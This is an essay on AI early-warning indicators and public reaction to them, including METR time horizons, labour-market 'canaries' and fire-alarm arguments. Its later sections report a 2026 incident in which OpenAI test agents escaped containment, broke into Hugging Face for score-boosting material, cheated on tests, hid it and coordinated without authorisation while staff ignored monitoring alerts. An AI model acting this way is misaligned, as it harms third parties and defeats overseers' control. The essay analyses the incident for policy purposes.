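METR needs tasks that a system often fails in order to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. By early 2026, METR had few such tasks left. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours at least some of the time. The confidence interval around its 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

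The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 times are estimates. Small choices in the analysis began to affect the results too. METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the original figure for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours.

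Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but measuring how long people take to do them is slow. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimated that the existing, incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years to collect. Timing three people on one 40-hour task takes three working weeks in total. By the time METR has enough such tasks, AI systems may be able to do them.

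The November update extended the scale by adding much longer tasks. But in its reports on unreleased models, METR has relied on a handful of hard tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five. In observations from the same month, published in November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It relied mainly on the model's performance on one of them, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. That may well be enough to show which model is better, but not by how many hours.

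The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI, became saturated within 14 months of its launch. When Epoch released the tier in July 2025, the best system scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The test could hardly distinguish between weak systems at launch, because nearly all of them failed nearly every problem, or between strong systems by the end, because they solved nearly every problem. On a test of 50 problems, two systems with true success rates of 98 and 99.5 per cent would differ, on average, by less than one problem.

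Two months after that score, an Anthropic mathematician released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. FrontierMath's hardest tier could not have shown how much closer AI had come to such a proof since September, because scores had almost no room left to rise. A saturated test is still good evidence that AI has acquired an ability, but it no longer gives early warning of harder ones.

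### How people read the graph

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, helped make METR's graph famous. It used the trend to argue that AI might soon automate software development, and then AI research. It also assumed that each doubling in task length would take less time than the last. Going from five hours to ten working years takes about 12 doublings. That would take four and a half years at 4.5 months per doubling, but less than three years if the first took 4.5 months and each later one were 10 per cent shorter than the one before.

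METR's data gave little evidence about whether the doubling times would shorten in this way. One of the METR paper's lead authors pointed out, in METR's list of the measure's limitations, that this assumption alone could move the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050 in the AI Futures Project's timelines model.

Readers also used the graph to check the scenario, which is a better use of an indicator. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Another user called it strong evidence against *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, which on that user's reading reached four hours by the end of the year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought there was a reasonable case for 50 per cent horizons of eight hours by the end of 2025. He found that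 progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate, and revised his forecast. The measurement could have supported or weakened the case for rapid progress, and both users had some idea beforehand of what each result would mean.

Most people saw the graph without that preparation. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an early critique, criticised social media posts for extending a result about software to tasks in general, which METR had not done. By February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) was telling readers of a British local radio station's website that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The article did mention software, but doubling a system's time horizon does not make it twice as good. On the illustrative curve, a system whose horizon doubles from five hours to ten goes from 80 to about 88 per cent success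 on one-hour tasks.

The horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The most common mistake is to think that it measures how long an AI can work alone. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* makes this mistake, and also gives GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes instead of two seconds. Newsroom America and Faisal make a smaller mistake in their reports of the November 2026 update. Both say that the original graph showed a doubling about every four months, but the original figure was seven months, and about four was METR's later estimate for models released since 2023.

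The graph also reached policymakers. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that an international panel of experts prepares for governments.

In February 2026, *MIT Technology Review* published an article by Grace Huckins called *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*. Sydney Von Arx, of METR's technical staff, told her that people were "reading too much into the graph" in many ways, a remark Thompson took up in his own list of myths about it. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, questioned the basic idea that a task is harder because it takes people longer.

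METR had by then published its own long list of limitations. Horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. A system with a horizon of X hours can't necessarily take over every task shorter than X, because some work isn't worth automating below 98 per cent reliability. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the paper's author wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

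### Whether the trend survives its critics

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* attacked METR's choice of headline result. METR had rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder, such as a changing environment or limited resources. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time. Transformer argued that these tasks were more realistic and that METR should have led with the results on them, in which case its work would have had much less impact.

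The last point is probably right. But Kwa and colleagues had looked at the messier tasks separately and found that AI was improving on them at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. If that holds, messiness lowers the horizon without changing how fast it grows. The evidence came from models released up to early 2025 and from tasks that a computer could score, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of even messier work.

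ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, also found that the doubling time was much more stable than the horizons themselves. He reran METR's analysis with allowances for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

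But a doubling does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared how long tasks take humans with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of doublings between 2 and 30 minutes would look like an acceleration on METR's graph without requiring much improvement.

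The hardest objection to answer is that METR's measurements may not carry over to ordinary work. The people METR timed were new to each project, and Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own code than its maintainers did. A task that takes a contractor five hours might take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

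Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that, at 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI had found in its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. He compared the companies' own figures with estimates derived from another index of AI ability, not with METR's measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. His criticism applies mainly to people who extend the trend line to infer what AI can do in an office. It is weaker against METR's narrower claim that the rate of improvement matters more than any one model's horizon. The person who listed the limitations of METR's work still defends that claim.

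The slope of an early-warning indicator shows how fast a system is approaching a threshold, but estimating how much time is left also requires knowing the system's current level and where the threshold lies. METR's graph gives a good estimate of the slope and a rough estimate of the current level, but it doesn't show which time horizon would be dangerous.

### Young workers as canaries

Five months after METR's paper, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, covering millions of workers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or was already doing, and compared employment in each age group before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

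Their main estimate was that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. They compared workers within the same firm, so a company that cut jobs evenly across all occupations would not affect the result. Older workers in the exposed occupations did not suffer the same decline. Pay had changed little, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. A revised version in November 2025 put the relative decline at 16 per cent.

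The word "relative" is easy to overlook. Suppose employment rises from 100 to 105 in the least exposed occupations and falls from 100 to 91 in the most exposed. The relative decline is 13 per cent, although only 9 per cent of the most exposed jobs have gone. It would also be 13 per cent if employment stayed at 100 in the most exposed occupations and grew to 115 in the least exposed, with no jobs lost. In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations did fall, by about 6 per cent between late 2022 and July 2025.

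Other changes in those years could also explain the decline. Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. Comparing workers within a firm doesn't remove the effect of a shock that affects its programmers but not its receptionists. The three economists found that the pattern remained when they left out technology firms and computing jobs, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. But the decline began soon after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies could have reorganised their work around it.

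Other studies found much smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. These results are compatible with the Stanford one. If young workers in exposed occupations make up 2 per cent of all workers, a 13 per cent fall among them reduces total employment by about a quarter of 1 per cent, which is easy to miss in national figures.

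Follow-up papers in 2026 narrowed the dispute but did not end it. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his colleagues returned to the main objections and argued that interest rates did not explain the pattern. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but they did find tentative evidence that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. If so, unemployment among existing workers would not capture the effect, because the people affected were never hired into those occupations.

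The press was less tentative. On the day the Stanford paper appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* ran a headline saying AI was "wrecking" young Americans' job prospects. Three weeks later, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told reporters that AI might be part of the reason graduates were having trouble finding work, but that it was hard to say how large a part. In November 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report job losses caused by AI to the Department of Labor. Such reports would give the cause of job losses, which payroll records don't show.

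If AI is the cause, it has already harmed the young workers. Their losses could still be a warning for older workers, as the title implies, but the paper did not specify what should follow, or by when. If experienced workers keep their jobs for another five years, some people will call the warning a false alarm and others will say it is too early to tell.

### What people repeated and what they dropped

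METR's number was easy to pass on because it was measured in hours of work, which make sense even to readers who don't know what a benchmark score of 64 per cent means. The points on the graph also lay close to a straight line, each new model added another point, and anyone could extend the line to a future date. But the unit caused much of the confusion, since "a five-hour AI" sounds like a machine that works for five hours.

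The reliability level was one of the first details people dropped, though headlines could have included it. METR has always published 80 per cent horizons too, and their doubling time is almost the same as that of the 50 per cent horizons. If they are still about a fifth as long, headlines based on them in November 2026 would have reported that AI could do a day's work rather than a week's. People also stopped mentioning that the measurement covered only tidy, checkable tasks, and they left out the confidence intervals, which by then were too wide to support most comparisons between rival models.

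The Stanford figure came with fewer technical conditions that coverage could drop. It described people readers knew, often their own children, and the payroll data were only weeks old at a time when most arguments about AI and jobs were still about the future. The paper's title supplied the metaphor, but headlines left out its question mark, the comparison group, and the limit to the most exposed occupations.

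## Whether a warning changes what people say and do

A warning can be correct and reach millions of people without changing what they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2017 that this would happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as people. He thought no development would serve as a "fire alarm" for AGI, a signal that makes it socially acceptable to act. If he was right, Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries could be accurate and still give the public little chance to influence anything.

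### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky took the idea from an experiment that psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let what looked like smoke into the room through a vent.

| People in the room | Result |
| --- | --- |
| One student alone | 75% reported the smoke |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of the students reported it |
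| Three students, no actors | Someone reported it in 3 of 8 groups |

In the other five groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each of the three students had been as likely to report it as a student alone, at least one would have done so in about 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³ = 0.984). Even with only eight groups, chance does not plausibly explain why five failed to report it.

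Yudkowsky thought the students were afraid of looking frightened. Each tried to seem calm while checking the others' reactions, and saw only people who seemed calm. Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, that people in relaxed company don't recognise the smoke as a danger at all. The difference matters for designing indicators because clearer evidence should help people who have misread the situation, but may do little for people who have read it correctly and are embarrassed to say so.

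Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who sees smoke seeping under a door has better reason to believe in a fire than someone who only hears an alarm. He couldn't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there was a fire. He argued that people leave anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, which game theorists call common knowledge, so nobody looks foolish by walking out.

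He gave several reasons for thinking that AGI would have no such alarm. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Researchers also tend to judge how far off something is by how hard it would be to do with today's tools. People can always explain an achievement away, too. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, they learned something about computers but also that chess needed less intelligence than they had supposed.

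Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One answer was a score of 80 to 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, the puzzles Etzioni later used to illustrate one of his canaries. Within months, AI performance on these puzzles improved greatly but remained below 80 per cent.

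These examples show that experts can be badly surprised, but Yudkowsky chose them because they were surprises, so they don't show how often experts see a technology coming. His argument about institutions, which doesn't depend on these examples, is that an organisation that has already ignored good reasons to prepare is unlikely to respond competently to the next, more ambiguous sign.

### Alarms that people ignore

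Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agreed that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but disagreed about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily once a person in a vest gave them. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

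This evidence shows that people sometimes ignore alarms, but it is a poor guide to how often, since Grace relied largely on demonstrations and social media posts. Her better point is that alarms have several effects, most of which come in degrees. An alarm wakes people who are asleep, makes an unbearable noise, and gives nervous people a reason they can give for leaving besides their own nerves. In an office or a university, it also means that somebody in charge wants the building empty, so people can leave because they were told to, without seeming to lack courage.

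She then listed risks that people had taken seriously even though there was no single moment when everyone agreed. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer, others investigated, and after the US National Academy of Sciences backed the hypothesis in 1976, several countries banned some uses of the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, began with a handful of researchers and led to a conference on safety at Asilomar, although other scientists objected until the end. Climate change and Covid also prompted a lot of action without general agreement. Of the events on her list, the bombing of Hiroshima came closest to a worldwide alarm, but Japan had still not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

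Grace therefore expected concern about AI to grow slowly, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Her cases are good evidence that societies can act without an alarm, but weaker evidence that they act soon enough. She admitted that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

She also observed that people build fire alarms, decide beforehand what the noise will mean, and teach everyone to go outside when they hear it. They write this rule long before any fire, so nobody can accuse them of panicking. On this view, an AI indicator becomes more like an alarm when officials decide in advance how to respond to it, as the US Bureau of Mines did for canaries.

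### Who says what an event means

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked how issues come to the attention of the US government. He found that people who want a policy often have it ready long before there is any demand for it. They wait for a problem it might solve and for politicians willing to listen. When all of these are present together, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. Kingdon thought that a disaster can open one but seldom does so alone. It usually has to confirm an existing worry or be followed by similar events.

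Thomas Birkland developed the idea of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined it as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concluded that an event's effect depends largely on who is organised to use it. Scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation after each earthquake. No comparable group did so after hurricanes, which did less to change the agenda in Congress. Groups that benefit from existing policy also organise, and try to persuade people that the event was minor or exceptional.

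The idea has reached AI policy. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) warned that rapid progress towards global rules might become politically feasible only in a crisis. Four months later, an event made it possible to test all these accounts. If Yudkowsky was right, people would argue about the event, but it would not make anyone newly feel free to act. Grace's account suggests another turn of the ratchet. Kingdon and Birkland would expect attention to rise suddenly and many old proposals to resurface at once, each with its own explanation of what had happened.

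### The reaction to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would improve their scores. The immediate damage was limited.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. By 24 July, many people were calling it a "warning shot", according to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. The same day, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) called the incident the most important news of a week in which Washington and Beijing had been arguing about whose models other countries should use. OpenAI also used the term "warning shot" in a report on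 26 August, according to Slabe (2026) in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*.

Semafor reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and that the company had stopped training the model involved. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

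On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a signatory. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the letter as asking Washington to help plan a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed publicly and was surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom".

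Calls to slow AI development increased in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that on the 6th, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. Two days later, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over what he saw as irresponsible development at the company and its competitors. By 12 September, Amodei and Altman were calling for a slowdown and OpenAI was delaying its sale of shares to the public, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

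Politicians had acted sooner, with Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiling the AI Kill Switch Act on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build the means to shut down their systems. In September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. President Trump met executives of AI companies at the White House on 29 September. He opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain from it.

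A Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on 30 September. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Altman declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, told the senators "these are our warning shots". Josh Hawley, the chairman, asked why companies should not simply pay for what their systems break. Paul Ohm, a law professor, recommended strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, where AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Several senators brought up China. Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if America did, while Ruben Gallego doubted that a government which restricts the internet so tightly would let AI agents run loose.

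The legal consequences also came quickly. On 29 September, the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, asking a Californian court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that by early November the Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida had opened inquiries.

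### Old proposals, new occasion

Much of this had begun before the break-in. On 4 June, Anthropic said that "it would be good for the world to have the option" to slow or pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as agreeing that the most advanced AI needed regulation soon. Axios published this on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack and five days before anyone outside OpenAI could have known whose models were responsible.

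This fits Kingdon's account well. Lieu and Moran are very unlikely to have written a bill with revenue thresholds and daily penalties overnight. The campaign group ControlAI responded by renewing its existing call for a ban on superintelligence. Hugging Face, the one organisation with an obvious grievance, did not ask for new rules. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first found it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had done all this by themselves. Bolt (2026) reports in *Even After an AI Cyberattack* that Delangue said in September that existing cybercrime laws were probably enough. Other companies' disclosures kept the subject in the news. Anthropic found three intrusions in its own earlier tests, and Meta reported something similar. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found agents in a test directing potentially harmful activity at real people.

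Altman is the clearest example of someone who seems to have changed his position. He had been a leading advocate of faster development, and OpenAI had argued for a different approach when Anthropic proposed its option to pause. He already favoured regulation by mid-July, but people can favour regulation without wanting to slow development. His company also stopped training a model, which is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter.

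### Three explanations of one event

People who agreed that the incident was serious disagreed about what kind of incident it was. Many safety researchers saw a loss of control, the kind of event they had been predicting for years. Hobbhahn asked what to expect from much more powerful models if companies could not contain this one. METR president Chris Painter, whose organization had investigated the break-in, told the Senate that the agents had worked out how to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. Around 1,200 of them had exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

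Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, called the incident an ordinary failure by an ordinary company. OpenAI had lowered its models' safeguards for the test and had not sealed the environment properly. Klonick, a law professor, thought OpenAI's announcement presented this carelessness as proof of how capable its models were. She borrowed the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. She worried that such hype leads legislators to the wrong remedies. A kill switch, which is meant for machines that are too powerful, would do nothing about missing audits, unclear liability or lax security inside the laboratories. She added that a bad rule is hard to remove once companies have adapted to it, and cited website cookie notices as an example.

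Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more evidence, because OpenAI had by then published its own account. They used it to reconstruct what the company's staff had noticed and how the staff had responded.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Agents using a message board, and disallowed internet access | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert in the research environment | Advised that the test need not stop |
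| 5 July | A more serious alert | Made partial fixes and resumed on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | | (The break-in at Hugging Face) |
| 19–20 July | Another alert, then confirmation that its own models were responsible | Shut the research models down on 23 July |
| 29 July | One last copy of a model still running | |

This is a small test of the fire-alarm argument inside a single company. OpenAI's alarms went off and the work continued, as Grace's examples would suggest. The break-in came 45 days after the first sign. OpenAI lost this time because its staff did not agree that the signs called for a halt, and they apparently had no rule to settle the question. The table leaves out alerts that came to nothing, so it makes their decisions look worse than they may have seemed at the time. One OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so people there may have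 grown used to them.

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that investigators should start with management's decisions. If investigators first ask why the models behaved as they did, they risk helping the company argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) criticised journalists and experts who, he thought, had repeated and embellished the industry's story. Lieu, for instance, had written that the agents "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack", and other commentators wrote of AI societies and civilisations. Higgins was right that such language greatly exaggerated the facts. He also noted that METR's investigation did not cover how good OpenAI's safeguards were. But he overcorrected when he wrote that the agents were coordinating as OpenAI had instructed them to. OpenAI's own report listed unauthorised communication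 among the problems, and Painter's testimony about concealment is hard to reconcile with agents merely following directions.

The accounts of negligence and loss of control are compatible, because a company can lose control of a system through negligence. The two camps disagree about whether good ordinary precautions would have been enough, and whether they will still be enough for more capable systems. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, and that the nuclear industry often physically disconnects such systems from the internet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network agreed that companies should build stronger containment, but thought they should prepare for even the best practice to fail. The July break-in can't settle this disagreement, because OpenAI did not use the best practice.

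The fear of wrong remedies also seems to have been somewhat exaggerated. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents, a measure Klonick herself recommended. Much of the "Rogue AI" hearing was about who should pay for damage. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) accepted that controlling AI is an unsolved technical problem, but still called for legal oversight of what companies do before they release a model, which is close to what Klonick wanted. OpenAI also postponed selling its shares, which would be surprising if it were using the break-in to advertise them, although it may have had other reasons for the delay.

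Abroad, people disagreed about who would gain from the alarm. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (September 2026) advised readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. People on both sides of the argument often overlook that a company can benefit from a true warning. The benefit is a reason to check the warning and to be careful about who writes the rules.

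The argument would have been shorter if someone had written down beforehand what a break-in like this would mean. The closest anyone came was a question in Rosenberg and colleagues' 2023 project about whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics had said they would be worried if evaluators did find this. The break-in resembles that description but doesn't clearly meet it, so the sceptics could reasonably say that it didn't count.

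### Permission to speak and reasons to wait

Yudkowsky predicted that no sign would produce general agreement that AGI was near, and the break-in did not produce it. People with very different views about AGI could accept the break-in as evidence about whether companies can control the agents they already have. His prediction has held if it is read strictly, as a claim about timing. It is also hard to refute, because he allowed for a general panic and said in advance that any panic would be based on terrible reasoning.

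His broader suggestion, that people would keep feeling too foolish to act, looks weaker. A week after OpenAI's announcement, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* still complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications, but by September senior people at the leading companies were stating their fears under their own names. Coxon's resignation post accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views, and that millions of people were only now discovering that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds.

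Grace had partly anticipated this. She thought a statement by someone like Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than any technical result was, because the speaker takes responsibility for judging that there is danger. Coxon was far less famous than Hawking, but he gave up his job, which made his fear easier to believe. A count of views doesn't measure how many people were persuaded, and there is no comparable figure for the break-in.

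People who have said they are afraid may still have a good reason not to act. While someone who leaves a smoky room early loses nothing if the others stay, a company that slows down early may lose its market. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma. A simple example shows how a warning might affect it. The numbers are invented, and each is the value of the outcome to the company that is choosing.

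| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Racing is the better choice for each company whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that both slow down (3 each) rather than both race (2 each). Racing remains the better choice even when everyone knows these numbers.

Now suppose that a frightening incident persuades both companies that racing may end in disaster. Racing is then worth only 2.5 to a company if its rival slows down and 1.5 if its rival races. Slowing down is now better if the rival also slows (3 against 2.5), but still worse if the rival races (1 against 1.5), so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A signal could make a difference if both companies have heard it and each knows that the other has, and so could a law that binds them both.

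This seems close to what company leaders were saying in September, when they asked governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. It also divided the senators, though the rival they had in mind was China rather than another company. Neither Yudkowsky nor Grace put much weight on competition. They were explaining why people stay silent, but by the autumn of 2026 silence was no longer the main obstacle.

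### What the polls can show

Two national polls measured American opinion that autumn. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too quickly, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

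Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in early October that 66 per cent of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and 12 per cent wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, sampling error alone would seldom produce a shift of more than about four points, so opinion probably changed.

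These polls don't show whether the break-in raised support. AP-NORC has only one reading, with no earlier one to compare it with. Navigator's two readings, 60 and 66 per cent, are ten months apart. Support might have risen by 0.6 points a month throughout, with no effect from the break-in, or it might have stayed at 60 per cent until 21 July and then jumped, in which case the break-in could account for the whole rise.

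Another of Navigator's questions is closer to a proper tracker. It asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. AI was among the five for 7 per cent of respondents in December 2025, 11 per cent in August, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. Focusing-event theory would predict a change in this measure, because the theory is about which issues get attention, not which side people take. The rise was steep, but AI remained far behind inflation and the cost of living, which 61 per cent chose.

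The timing makes it hard to attribute the increase to the July break-in. The published figures skip from December to August, so there is no reading from just before the break-in. The share rose by four points over those eight months and by ten points over the next two, so most of the increase came after the August reading, when the break-in was already public. That later rise coincided with OpenAI's full report, Coxon's resignation, the chief executives' calls for a slowdown and the Senate hearing. Some of these were consequences of the break-in, but Coxon might have resigned anyway. His complaint was about how the companies were behaving in general, as Huamani (2026) reported.

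Americans also had other reasons to worry. Axios noted that they had been souring on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres well before extinction became a popular topic. Data centres were an issue in the midterm campaigns. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, in a report that appeared as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). He would fit comfortably among the 64 per cent without ever having heard of Hugging Face. Navigator did ask about specific concerns, and 44 per cent put safety and security among their top two. But that answer combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so it can't show which of them people had in mind. (Whether one worry about AI crowds out another is a separate question, which researchers have tested with experiments.)

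To isolate the effect of one event, pollsters would need to ask the same question shortly before and after it. This works best if a survey is already under way when the news breaks, because researchers can then compare similar people interviewed the day before and the day after. Asking respondents whether they have heard of the event is less useful, since people who follow AI news probably already differed from everyone else. A jump in the first week may also fade, so the pollsters would have to ask again a few months later. They can't schedule a survey around an incident they don't expect, but asking a short set of fixed questions every week would give them answers from before and after most incidents.

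## Whether indicators focus public debate or narrow it

People who follow one sign of danger have less time for others. Cremer and Whittlestone saw this as an advantage because a definite sign would give citizens and specialists something to discuss together. But it is a disadvantage if the signs experts pick push other harms, or other people, out of the debate.

### Too many problems and too little attention

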